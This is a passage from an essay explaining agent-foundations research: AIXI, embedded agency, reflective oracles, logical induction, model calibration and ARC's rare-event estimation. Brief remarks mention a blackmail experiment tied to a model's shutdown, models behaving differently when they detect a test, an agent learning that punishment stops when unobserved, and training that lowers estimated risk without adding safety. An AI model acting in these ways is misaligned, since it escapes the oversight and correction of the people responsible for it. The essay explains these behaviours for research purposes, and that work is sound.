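After two bits, the second and fourth programs predict another 1, so the predictor gives it a probability of 81%. After three bits, the probability of a fourth 1 is 94%. With all possible programs included, the chance of a 0 after $n$ ones falls roughly as $1/n$, according to *Could the physical world be emergent instead of fundamental* (2017). The weights depend on the programming language, but *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) notes that switching languages changes the number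 of wrong predictions only by a constant.

No computer can carry this out, because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell whether a given program will ever print its next bit. Like Shannon's full search of the chess tree, it is an ideal that practical methods can approximate.

Soares presents Solomonoff induction as the solution to a scoring problem. On each turn, a predictor's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the bit that arrived. In base 2, a predictor that gave the right bit 81% scores about −0.30, and one that gave it 50% scores −1. The overall score is a weighted sum of the predictor's scores in every computable world, with more weight on simpler worlds. It depends only on accuracy, so nobody has to prefer a world of ones to a world of zeros for it to be defined.

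### AIXI

In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended this to AIXI, an agent that acts. The programs now take the agent's actions as input and return an observation and a reward. AIXI keeps the programs that fit its record so far. It then considers every sequence of actions up to some fixed horizon, and calculates the expected total reward of each:

$$\text{value}(a_1, \dots, a_h) = \sum_M w_M \, R_M(a_1, \dots, a_h).$$

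Here $w_M$ is program $M$'s share of the weight, and $R_M$ is the total reward if $M$ is the true environment. AIXI takes the first action of the best sequence, observes the result, and recalculates.

Suppose two programs remain, with shares of 80% and 20%. The left lever earns 0.5 under the first program and nothing under the second, and the right lever earns 0.3 under the first and 1 under the second. The left lever has an expected reward of $0.8 \cdot 0.5 = 0.4$ and the right lever $0.8 \cdot 0.3 + 0.2 \cdot 1 = 0.44$, so AIXI pulls the right one.

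AIXI is an expected-utility maximizer whose utility is the reward it will observe. Its predictions come from Solomonoff's method, which doesn't need a utility function, so we can ask which of its failures come from the predictions and which from the reward.

### The wall between agent and world

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to someone playing a video game. The player watches the screen and presses buttons, but nothing in the game can alter the player. AIXI's environment likewise affects it only through observations and rewards.

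Soares illustrates the difficulty with the Heating Up game. An agent faces a box of ten prizes. It can take one, or do an enormous calculation to crack the box open and take all ten. If a thermometer detects too much heat from the agent's hardware, the box destroys the prizes. The outcome depends on how the agent computed its action as well as on which action it took, but AIXI's programs receive only the action. In reply, a reader suggested giving the computer heat sensors, so that the information would be part of its observations. This would help the agent notice that it is hot. But two agents that send the same command, one after a short calculation and one after a long one, should get different results, and a program that receives only the command can't distinguish them.

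Limiting the programs to a manageable size creates another problem. Suppose a computable version of the predictor considers about a thousand short programs and lets each run for a million steps per turn. The predictor then needs about a billion steps per turn, and simulating any world that contains it takes at least as many. No program it considers is allowed that many steps, so it assigns zero probability to its own existence.

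Such a predictor might still do well, since a small program can describe the general behaviour of something much larger, as a person can think about a galaxy. But it would be reasoning about a computation it can't carry out, which requires a theory of logical uncertainty.

### The anvil

Bensinger argues in *The Problem with AIXI* (2014) that AIXI can't understand its own destruction. Each of its hypotheses is a program that keeps supplying observations, and AIXI assumes that its own formula will choose its future actions. If AIXI considers dropping an anvil on its head, it may expect to keep seeing the laboratory. If it has noticed that its camera lens gets gritty, it may expect smashing the camera to improve the view.

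The same problem arises with changes that don't destroy AIXI. Even if AIXI could perfectly predict the output of a sensor that reads its own memory chips, it wouldn't consider that damage to the chips could change how it chooses.

Bensinger's post is a dialogue with an imaginary defender of AIXI, who proposes several repairs. One is to punish AIXI a little whenever it approaches something dangerous. This might keep it away from cliffs, but that would be little help if its job were to rescue climbers. AIXI would also be learning what its trainers consider dangerous, and it might learn that the punishments stop when nobody is near the button that delivers them.

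Another repair is to add programs that halt, so that AIXI can represent the end of its experience. But these programs are longer, so they start with less weight. If "carry on as before, but stop when an anvil falls" takes 20 more bits to write than "carry on as before", it starts with about a millionth of the weight. Both programs fit everything AIXI has seen, so their relative weights stay the same until the anvil falls.

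A reader objected that children make this sort of mistake too, but survive because their parents watch them. Bensinger agreed that the right structure isn't enough without experience, but thought people can learn that they are mortal from what happens to others. Another reader imagined a single AIXI running on machines in several cities. Whenever a machine is destroyed, the agent can no longer see or act in that city, so it could learn to protect the remaining machines. This seems right, and it narrows the claim. AIXI can learn about damage that leaves it running, but has trouble with events that end its observations or change how it chooses.

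None of this depends on the reward. A pure predictor with the same hypotheses would be just as wrong about the anvil, but it would only make a bad forecast, whereas AIXI acts on its forecast and may drop the anvil.

### Which worlds contain the agent

The agenda's first question is which environments to consider. Almost all Turing machines contain no copy of a given agent, so scoring the agent on all of them would be strange. The obvious fix is to use only the machines that do contain it, but this requires a formal account of what it means for a machine to "embed" an algorithm, and Soares points out that nobody has one. A laptop and a room full of clerks can run the same program without having any parts in common. A definition that is too strict will exclude one of them, and under one that is too loose, almost any complicated object will count as running almost anything.

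The list also has to include the real world. A learner meant to surpass its designers' science shouldn't take that science for granted. Current physics seems computable to any finite precision, but physics once seemed Newtonian. The question of what the list should include doesn't involve values.

### What counts as a simple world

The second question is how to favour simple worlds. For AIXI, the simplest hypothesis is the shortest program that produces its observations. Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, object that this isn't the same as the simplest physics. The laws of physics don't include a description of the agent's camera, so to predict what the camera will show, a program also needs a bridge rule, which specifies where the agent is and how the state of the universe becomes pixels. The bridge rule may well be longer than the laws.

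This makes some absurd hypotheses look simple. If someone throws a towel over AIXI's camera, "all pixels are black" is a very short description of what the agent observes, so adding the rule "when all pixels are black, the laws of physics change" to a hypothesis adds only a few bits. Stating the same rule in physical terms would take far more bits, because it would have to pick out one camera among all the objects in the universe and describe its circuits.

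One reply is that Solomonoff's predictor would learn the bridge rule quickly anyway. If the rule takes a thousand bits to specify, the predictor needs only about a thousand bits' worth of mistakes to learn it. Kosoy and Appel answer that an agent that must act doesn't learn so easily from its mistakes. A six-digit password contains only about 20 bits, but an agent that learns nothing from a wrong guess except that it was wrong may need a million attempts. A single mistake can also be irreversible.

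They also point out that AIXI takes its own existence for granted, so it can't favour a theory for explaining how the agent came to exist. People count such an explanation in favour of evolution, and then use evolution to predict that bacteria will become resistant to antibiotics. Like the first question, this one concerns only what the agent should believe.

### Where values enter

The third question is how to score the agent. Scoring it on accuracy is enough only up to a point. Suppose a predictor watches a lamp that someone switches on or off each day according to a coin toss. No predictor can average better than −1 a day. But suppose one of the predictor's possible outputs blows a fuse. Once it produces that output, the lamp stays off, and it scores 0 every day by predicting "off" with certainty.

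Soares asks whether a learner should score better for making its environment easier to predict, or for building new sensors. An accuracy score compares only predictors when the history is fixed, but it also compares histories when the predictor's output helps determine which one happens. For example, it would rank a dark room above a lit one because the dark room is easier to predict. Accuracy can't settle whether that ranking is right, because that is a value judgment. Designers can avoid the judgment for a pure predictor by scoring it only on events its predictions can't influence. They can't do this for an agent, because its actions are supposed to influence events.

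An agent's values don't have to form a utility function. For example, an agent could use Solomonoff's method to estimate the chance that a plan loses a diamond, and reject any plan for which that chance is above 1%. AIXI, by contrast, needs numerical rewards because it averages them over the possible environments.

An agent that values only the rewards it observes also ignores everything it won't observe. Suppose a robot can save a family only by driving into a fire that will destroy it. If it counts only observed rewards, it places no value on the rescue, however well it understands fire. One reader of *The Problem with AIXI* proposed defining utility over the world-model instead, and claimed that the self-modelling problem would then disappear because the agent could find itself in the model. The robot could then value the family's survival, if somebody could identify the family in the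 model. But AIXI with a new utility function would still have no hypothesis in which the anvil destroys it. Changing what the agent values and changing which hypotheses it can consider are independent repairs, and an embedded agent needs both.

### Reflective oracles

AIXI can't consider a world that contains another AIXI, because all its hypotheses are computable and AIXI is not. MIRI researchers addressed this in 2015 with reflective oracles. A reflective oracle answers questions such as whether a program outputs 1 with a probability above one half, even when the program consults the oracle.

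The oracle may answer at random when the true probability is exactly on the boundary. This avoids the contradiction that would otherwise arise when a program queries the oracle about itself and then does the opposite of what the oracle predicted. If the oracle answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, which puts the probability on the boundary, where a random answer is allowed.

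With such an oracle, an agent of AIXI's type can include itself among its hypotheses. This helps with the grain of truth problem, an old difficulty in game theory. Players who learn about each other should each give some probability to what the others are really doing, but a player clever enough to use its beliefs well is often too complicated for the others' beliefs to include. In 2016 Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein showed that an algorithm can approximate a reflective oracle. The algorithm's guesses eventually settle on the right answers, but there is no general way to tell when they have. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the result to every computable game. It gives strategies that approach an equilibrium, where no player could gain much by switching, even if the players don't know the rules at the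 start. It also constructs an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy.

Wyeth and Hutter consider this approach excellent and perhaps underrated. Its main weakness, in their view, is that the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how the agent would treat improvements to itself. The agent maximizes reward and players in a game need payoffs, but the oracle needs neither because it only answers questions about what programs will output.

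### Agents that predict their own actions

Another way to put the agent into its world is to let it predict its own actions along with everything else. Wyeth and Hutter analyse the most direct version, which they call joint AIXI. It applies Solomonoff's method to the whole record of actions and observations, as if one program had produced both, and then plans for reward as AIXI does.

People had usually assumed without proof that this fails. Wyeth and Hutter prove that it can fail, even in a very simple world where the reward always equals the agent's last action. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident of this rule. The failure comes from programs that stop printing, which make the probabilities for the next bit add up to less than one. If the designer rescales them to add up to one, the agent learns any deterministic computable environment. It isn't known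 whether something similar holds for environments that involve chance. The failure requires an uncomputable sequence of actions, which joint AIXI might never choose, so it also isn't known how the agent would do in practice.

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) describe agents whose hypotheses are whole universes, each of which includes the agent, its way of learning, and any other agents. If the true universe is among the hypotheses, the agent's predictions converge to the truth, even when the other agents are learning too. Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to construct agents that satisfy this condition.

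They also find that the preference for short programs makes an agent expect others to resemble it. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two different agents, because a program can reuse most of the first agent's description for the second. The agent can therefore learn something about the others from its own behaviour. AIXI can't make this inference because it doesn't treat itself as part of the world. These agents still choose actions by expected reward.

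### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

Kosoy and Appel abandon the division into actions and observations as the basic description of the world. Their hypotheses jointly describe physical states and the results of computations, and a construction called the bridge transform determines which computations the physical world runs. Roughly, the world runs a computation if some physical fact depends on its result. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) uses the example of 7 × 9. If someone enters it into a working calculator, the display depends on the answer, so the world has run the computation. The world has not run it if no physical fact would differ had the answer been 42.

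This gives a formal answer to the agenda's first question. An agent locates itself in a universe by determining on which inputs the universe runs the agent's code. The towel is also no longer a problem, because a rule about one camera's pixels is complicated when written in terms of physics.

The agent is "infra-Bayesian" in that it considers a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and picks the policy whose worst expected loss across the set is smallest. If one policy has an expected loss of 2 under one distribution and 9 under another, and a second policy has 6 under both, the agent picks the second. An agent that gave the distributions equal weight would pick the first, which has an average loss of 5.5. The loss function is a utility function with the sign reversed, but it depends on which computations the universe runs rather than on what the agent sees. Because the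 agent minimizes its worst-case expected loss, it isn't an ordinary expected-utility maximizer.

In the first version, the set of possibilities always included the one in which the universe runs every computation. If the agent's designers assigned a loss to computations that amount to someone suffering, the worst case would include that suffering whatever the agent did, so the agent would have no reason to prevent it. A later review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* calls this conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory. The 2025 post changes the bridge transform to remove the restriction.

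This is probably the most complete answer to the 2014 questions, but it is more a set of definitions than a theory of learning. Kosoy and Appel developed the theory partly to get agents that learn faster than AIXI-like ones, but they had not proved that their agents do.

| Framework | Does it model itself as part of the world? | What it optimizes |
|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff induction | No | Nothing; accuracy is the only score |
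| AIXI | No | Expected reward |
| AIXI with a reflective oracle | It can consider agents of its own type | Expected reward |
| Joint AIXI | It treats its actions as part of the data | Expected reward |
| Embedded Bayesian agents | Yes, along with how it learns | Expected reward |
| Infra-Bayesian physicalism | Yes, as a computation the universe runs | Worst-case expected loss over computations |

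Every agent in the table needs a reward or a loss, but only to choose what to do. The parts that place the agent in the world (the oracle, the joint predictions and the bridge transform) would work equally well with a different rule for choosing actions.

### What trained models know about themselves

Developers don't give a language model a formal prior over universes. In the first stage of training, they score it by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the next piece of text, much as Soares scores a predictor. The text already exists, so the model's guesses can't change it and scoring accuracy is enough. In later training with reinforcement learning, the model's outputs determine what happens next and the reward has to rank the results, so values enter at the same point as in the theory.

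Meulemans and colleagues suggest that their embedded agents are a good theoretical model of current AI agents, because both predict actions and observations together. A language model working on a task reads a transcript that contains its own earlier commands as well as the computer's replies. But Meulemans and colleagues note that in reinforcement learning, the predictive model is usually only a starting point for the policy. A trained model's hypotheses also may not include anything like the true universe.

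The anvil problem in its original form doesn't apply to language models. Their training data describes broken computers, brain damage and discontinued software, and nothing in their design prevents them from applying that information to themselves. In the blackmail experiment, Claude recognized that it was the system due to be shut down.

A model can have the right hypothesis available and still have inaccurate beliefs about itself. In *Me, Myself, and AI*, Laine, Chughtai and colleagues (2024) tested 16 language models on more than 13,000 questions about themselves and their situation. The models had to recall facts about language models, predict their own outputs, and judge whether a piece of text came from a test or from real use. All the models did better than chance, but even the best, Claude 3 Opus, was far below the human baseline on some tasks. Models have improved a lot since then,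 so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

A model could answer many of these questions from what it has read about models in general. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested for knowledge that is harder to get that way. They trained a model to predict features of its own answers to hypothetical prompts, then trained a second model to predict the same features of the first model's answers. On new kinds of prompts, Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour by further training, its predictions shifted towards the new behaviour. AIXI can't represent this kind of change. But 48.5% is far from reliable, and the models failed on more complex tasks.

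This self-knowledge removes much of the practical reason for solving naturalized induction. Language models acquired a workable understanding of themselves as physical objects from human writing, whereas in 2014 it was reasonable to think that a learner might need the right formal prior first. Too much self-knowledge can also be dangerous, as too little can, because a model that can tell a test from real use can behave differently in the two.

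It doesn't answer the agenda's questions, though. A model can output the statement that it runs on a server without anyone having defined what it means for a server to run it, and its accuracy on familiar facts is weak evidence that it will be accurate about changes nobody has written about. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to know why a system would go on working outside the test environment. We can trace AIXI's mistake about the anvil to its list of hypotheses and prove that more data of the same kind won't correct it. A language model has no such list to inspect, so its developers have to find out which new kinds of change to itself it misjudges by making the changes and seeing what happens.

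## Logical uncertainty: probabilities for unproved claims

A predictor that is part of the world it predicts will face computations too long for it to run. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a box that has one chute going in and two coming out. Inside, a Rube Goldberg machine, an elaborate arrangement of ramps and levers, sends a ball to one of the two exits. Someone who doesn't know which machine is in the box can't be sure where the ball will come out, and even someone with the complete plans may not be sure, because tracing the ball's path could take longer than they have.

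Standard probability theory assumes that reasoners are logically omniscient, meaning that they know every logical consequence of what they believe. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives an example. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "if 1 + 1 = 2, the digit is a 7" is a truth of arithmetic. Probability theory requires a claim to be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so a perfect reasoner must be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, even if it has never calculated the digit.

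The agenda treats almost all reasoning by an advanced system as logically uncertain, since the system can't work out every consequence of a plan or every effect of running a program. To make the subject manageable, Soares and Fallenstein consider probabilities for sentences of formal arithmetic, which can express a sentence that is true exactly when the ball leaves by the top chute.

### Impossible possibilities and logical priors

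The person with the plans has to consider the ball leaving by either chute, although one of these outcomes is logically impossible. The agenda's problem of impossible possibilities is how to reason about such cases. The usual ideal is to spread probability over every consistent way of labelling all sentences true or false. The resulting probabilities are called coherent. A limited reasoner can approximate this by keeping each labelling until a contradiction turns up.

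Suppose we care about two sentences, "the gear turns clockwise" and "the ball leaves by the top chute". There are four ways to label them true or false, and we first give each a probability of 25%, so the top chute gets 50%. Without looking at the box, we then prove that a clockwise gear sends the ball to the top chute. This eliminates one labelling. The top chute is used in two of the remaining three, so its probability rises to 67%. If we later prove, again without looking, that the gear turns clockwise, only one labelling is left and the probability is 100%.

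No program can calculate coherent probabilities to any desired accuracy. If one could, we could use it to write a second program that estimates the probability that it will itself print 0, then prints 1 if the estimate is above a half and 0 otherwise. Running the second program proves what it prints, so the coherent probability that it prints 0 is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The estimate is off by at least a half in both cases, because the program prints 0 exactly when the estimate is a half or less.

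The equal weights of 25% were arbitrary, and choosing better ones is the problem of logical priors. The choice will still matter after more proofs are found, because Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms for arithmetic leaves some sentences neither provable nor refutable. A good prior should allow for the consistent ways of settling these sentences, and a computer should be able to approximate it. In 2013 Marcus Hutter and colleagues defined a prior with many attractive properties, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed that no computer can approximate it. Soares and Fallenstein added that it wasn't yet clear which properties a prior should have.

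### A market in sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues answered with a single criterion, stated in terms of a stock market. Each sentence has a share that is worth \$1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for a sentence is the price at which anyone can buy or sell its share. A slow process publishes theorems, and by day $n$, for example, it might have published every theorem with a proof of at most $n$ characters.

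A trader is a rule for deciding each day what to buy and sell. It can use all the prices so far, including today's, but it has to be efficient, meaning that its computing time on day $n$ grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible gains have no limit. To value a trader's shares, Garrabrant and colleagues use every labelling that the published theorems haven't yet ruled out, including impossible possibilities. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no efficient trader can exploit.

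Consider a long list of claims of the form "this very distant digit of π is a 7". About one in ten is true, and we assume that nobody has an efficient way to tell which. Suppose the reasoner keeps pricing these claims at 0.3. A trader sells one share for \$0.30, waits until someone calculates the digit, then sells a share in another claim. It pays out \$1 one time in ten, so its average profit per share is

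$$0.3 - 0.1 = 0.2.$$

After a thousand sales, the trader has taken in \$300 and paid out about \$100. It loses \$0.70 whenever a claim is true, but in the long run only one claim in ten is true, so its losses from bad runs are limited while its gains grow forever. A logical inductor can't allow this, so the price has to fall. It can't settle at 0.05 either, because a trader could then buy shares and make an average of \$0.05 on each. The price has to approach 0.1, since traders could exploit anything else.

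Traders can also profit without knowing anything about a claim. If a claim costs \$0.20 and its negation \$0.30, a trader who buys both pays \$0.50 for a guaranteed dollar. Such trades force the two prices to add up to about \$1.

Some sentences refer to the market itself, such as "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". A trader that could buy at every price below 50 cents and sell at every other price would profit whatever the price was. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to change continuously with the price. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between. Reflective oracles avoid a similar paradox by answering at random when a probability exactly equals the threshold they are asked about.

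An algorithm can find such prices. Each day it considers more of the efficient traders, limits their budgets, and combines their orders into those of one large trader. It then finds prices that limit the large trader's gain that day to a tiny amount, with the daily limits small enough that their total stays bounded.

### What a logical inductor guarantees

Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that people have wanted from reasoning about unproved claims. They designed their algorithm to have two of them, being computable and hard to exploit, and proved that ten others follow.

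The probability that the logical inductor assigns to each sentence converges, and the limiting probabilities are coherent. More usefully, its probabilities follow many patterns long before anyone can prove the individual cases. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no proof covers all inputs at once. After some point, the logical inductor is nearly certain by day $n$ that the program will output one of these numbers on input $n$, even if running it on that input would take a million years. Its probabilities for the three outputs also add up to almost one before it knows which output is right. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results after checking enough of them.

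The prices are also calibrated in the long run. If the reasoner keeps giving claims a probability near 80%, and the proportion of them that are true converges, it converges to about 80%. For sentences that the axioms can neither prove nor disprove, the final price is strictly between 0 and 1. The final prices also give a positive probability to every consistent theory whose axioms a computer can list, including theories with infinitely many axioms. This provides much of what the agenda required of a logical prior.

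The list includes one property that we might want but cannot combine with the others. A reasoner with this property becomes certain of a general claim if it has seen every instance of the claim confirmed. No computable method can guarantee this and also have coherent beliefs in the limit.

The theory guarantees little about prices on any particular day. We could set every price to zero on day 23, and the sequence would still be a logical inductor, because no trader can make an unlimited profit from one bad day. No program can calculate, for every sentence, how long to wait for a good price. If one could, we could decide whether any sentence was provable by waiting that long and checking whether its price was close to 1, and no program can decide this for every sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues say they don't intend logical inductors for practical use. They compare logical inductors to Solomonoff's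 ideal predictor, which researchers can't run but resembles useful methods for combining the advice of many experts.

They also had no guarantee about questions such as what would follow if a proved theorem were false, and these questions matter for the agenda's logical counterfactuals. Their results on a reasoner's trust in its future beliefs are relevant to proofs about successors.

### Whether the bets need a utility function

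The agenda's two problem statements are about assigning probabilities and don't mention goals. A reasoner could have good probabilities about the Rube Goldberg machine without caring where the ball goes. But the argument for logical induction is about making money, and Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to the betting arguments behind expected utility theory. This could bring back the utility-maximizer assumption.

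The price a real gambler will pay for a bet matches their probability only if every extra pound is worth the same to them, at least for small stakes. Suppose someone has £100, and their utility is the square root of their money. They think a claim is 50% likely, and a share in it pays £100 if the claim is true. If they buy the share at £43.75, they end up with either £156.25 or £56.25, whose square roots are 12.5 and 7.5. The average is 10, which is also the square root of £100, so £43.75 is the most they'll pay. Treating that price as their probability would give 43.75% instead of 50%.

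In logical induction, however, nobody has to want the money. The traders are all the efficient trading rules, including absurd ones that lose money, and the reasoner is a list of numbers that changes each day. If a trader buys $s_i$ shares of claim $i$ at price $p_i$ (with $s_i$ negative when it sells), its profit once the claims are settled is

$$\sum_i s_i\,(t_i - p_i),$$

where $t_i$ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The difference $t_i - p_i$ is the reasoner's error on that claim. A trader with unlimited profits and limited losses has therefore found an efficient way to pick out errors that don't cancel.

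Profit here measures predictive error, and the criterion doesn't depend on how much anyone values an extra dollar. If we replaced each trader's wealth with its cube root, large gains would count for much less, but exactly the same traders would have limited losses and unlimited gains. Errors still add linearly, so an error of 0.2 on each of two claims counts as much as an error of 0.4 on one. Adding errors this way is much like averaging them and doesn't require a preference over outcomes.

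The betting argument for logical induction therefore assumes less than the coherence argument for utility functions. A money pump gives an agent a reason to change its preferences only if the agent minds losing money. But regardless of anyone's preferences, a predictor is doing worse than it could if it has a persistent error that an efficient rule can detect.

A system with limited computing power does need goals of some kind to decide what to think about, because it has to judge which answers will affect its choices. These goals need not be numerical utilities. An engineer who has an hour to work out where the ball will go, for example, shouldn't spend it on prime numbers. The algorithm, however, spreads its effort over all traders and sentences, and there is no obvious way to direct it to one question.

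### How well language models judge their own mathematics

A language model that assigns a probability to an unproved claim is in the same position as the person with the plans. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested whether such probabilities are accurate. They asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra for 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics about curved shapes, that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave a probability of success for each. The researchers removed eight conjectures that had already been solved and five with faulty wording, which left 87.

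| Stated chance of success | Conjectures | Average stated chance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The model's probabilities implied that it would solve about 54 conjectures, and it solved 9. A trader who knew no geometry could have sold a \$1 share in each forecast at the stated price, collecting \$53.67 and paying out \$9. The forecasts' Brier score, or average squared error, was 0.351, which is worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time. But the forecasts ranked the conjectures better than chance. In a random pair of one solved and one unsolved conjecture, the solved one had the higher forecast about 71% of the time. According to Khaitan and colleagues, the model often mistook a plausible first step for a complete proof.

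The experiment probably exaggerates the model's usual overconfidence. The model chose the conjectures by its own estimates, so the list left out those it thought it was unlikely to settle and would tend to include those whose chances it had overestimated. The model also forecast whether it would find a proof or a counterexample, not whether each conjecture was true, and a model could be good at one of these tasks and bad at the other.

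Research on other tasks suggests that calibration also depends on difficulty. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and Bien (2026) found that models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang (2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, some on high-precision mathematics, and found that the most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated.

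A developer can correct a known bias much as a trader would. If claims that a model rates at 60% are true 10% of the time, a simple formula can turn 60% into 10%. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) tried two such corrections on mathematical questions in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*. Both substantially reduced calibration error on the kind of questions used to fit them, but their performance on other datasets and models was often uneven. The researchers also got calibrated estimates from methods that don't rely on a single answer, such as asking the model to check its work.

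These results show that a system can settle open conjectures while its probabilities are still easy to exploit. They don't conflict with the theorems about logical inductors, which guarantee nothing about the first 87 claims.

### Estimating a network from its weights

Researchers can also be logically uncertain about a neural network. They have all its weights, so the proportion of possible inputs on which it does something catastrophic is a mathematical fact, but there are far too many inputs to check. The usual method is to try random inputs and count. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* explains why this fails for rare events. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each of which holds for one input in a million. The probability of catastrophe is then $10^{-18}$, so we would need about $10^{18}$ random inputs to estimate it by counting. If we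 know how the conditions combine, we can estimate each condition's probability separately and multiply them, which takes about three million inputs.

ARC wants algorithms that find and use this kind of structure. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) introduced the idea of a heuristic estimator, an algorithm that estimates a quantity from an argument that falls short of a proof. The title refers to mathematicians' common habit of treating quantities as independent until there is a reason not to.

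These estimators are meant to be deductive. Suppose a rough calculation from a network's structure gives an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 tested inputs. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. ARC thinks a deductive estimator should give $100/2^n$, where $2^n$ is the number of possible inputs, because it has no argument that the untested inputs behave like the tested ones. Even if the network always outputs 1, the estimate should be 1 only when the estimator has an explanation for that.

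A logical inductor does nearly the opposite. It can assign high probability to a pattern solely because the pattern has held so far, much as Hardy trusted Ramanujan's claims because of his track record. That is sensible for predicting many similar facts, but passing tests is poor evidence against a failure so rare that the tests were unlikely to reveal it.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) argues that a good estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. This resembles logical induction, in which no efficient trader can keep profiting from a predictable error. The paper also describes obstacles to building an accurate estimator that meets formal versions of this principle. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives an estimation algorithm for simple logic circuits that meets two other requirements: it takes account of proofs, and its estimate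 of a sum equals the sum of its estimates.

In 2025 ARC adopted a more concrete target, the matching sampling principle. This is the conjecture that every network has a short explanation of its structure that lets a deductive algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling does in about the same time. The explanation doesn't have to make sense to a person. ARC reported a method for networks with random weights and partial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer was trained.

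The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that its algorithm beats sampling on random networks, most clearly for rare events. With about as much computation as $N$ random samples, the algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than $1/N$ to within 30%. Sampling is almost useless for events that rare, because $N$ samples would usually contain no examples.

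The probability of a rare output is harder to estimate for a trained language model than for a random network. Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* estimated how often a transformer, the type of network behind language models, would favour a particular rare word or word fragment. According to a talk on the work, *Low probability estimation*, methods that extrapolated from the network's internal activity beat plain sampling. Importance sampling, which concentrates on inputs likely to produce the rare output and then corrects for oversampling them, did better still. ARC's theoretical results for random networks are therefore a long way from a reliable estimate for a trained language model.

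None of this work uses logical induction. ARC's algorithms pass statistics from one layer of a network to the next or approximate the network with simpler functions, without logical induction's market of traders. The calibration studies take their probabilities from models' answers, word probabilities and repeated runs.

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) estimators don't require the network to have a utility function, or to act as if it had one. They do require someone to define what counts as a catastrophe. ARC proposes using a second system that labels each output catastrophic or not, without rating how bad each catastrophe would be. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the next step as training the network to reduce the estimated probability of failure. Errors in the estimate then become more dangerous, because training can lower the estimate without making the network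 any safer.

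## Decision theory: what would happen if the agent acted otherwise

An agent that plans has to estimate what would happen if it took actions it will never take. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the difficulty with a deterministic program in a deterministic world. The program will take exactly one action, say turning left, and we ask what would happen if it turned right. No world with the same laws and starting point includes a right turn, so we have to change something to get a world that does, and then decide what else changes with it.

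The agenda lists two problems in decision theory. The first is to develop a theory of counterfactuals, which would let us identify the best action available to any agent. The second, narrower problem is to develop a theory of logical counterfactuals, which would tell us how other programs, such as copies or predictors of a fixed procedure, would behave if that procedure gave a different output.

Any method of choosing has to predict the result of each action and then rank the results. A utility function can rank the results, but it doesn't predict them. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015), the agenda's supporting paper on this topic, assumes in a footnote that preferences fit a utility function for simplicity, and adds that the problems arise however preferences are encoded.

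### A game against a copy

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect without communicating. The table gives the agent's payoff.

| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| The agent defects | 3 | 1 |

Suppose the other player is a perfect copy, running the same deterministic program on the same input. The two must act alike, so the agent gets 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects. To choose cooperation, it only needs to prefer 2 to 1, by any amount.

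The agenda also asks about a copy that does the same thing only 98% of the time. We can average the payoffs, using the probabilities that apply given each action:

$$\text{cooperate: } 0.98 \cdot 2 + 0.02 \cdot 0 = 1.96$$

$$\text{defect: } 0.98 \cdot 1 + 0.02 \cdot 3 = 1.04$$

Cooperating is still better, but the size of the payoffs now matters. If the payoff for defecting alone were 50 instead of 3, the four payoffs would keep their order, but defecting would average 1.98, more than cooperating. So the agent needs a rule for comparing gambles, such as expected utility. Another rule is to pick the action with the best worst case, which uses only the order of the payoffs. An agent with that rule defects against the 98% copy, because defecting never yields less than 1.

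### Why causal reasoning defects

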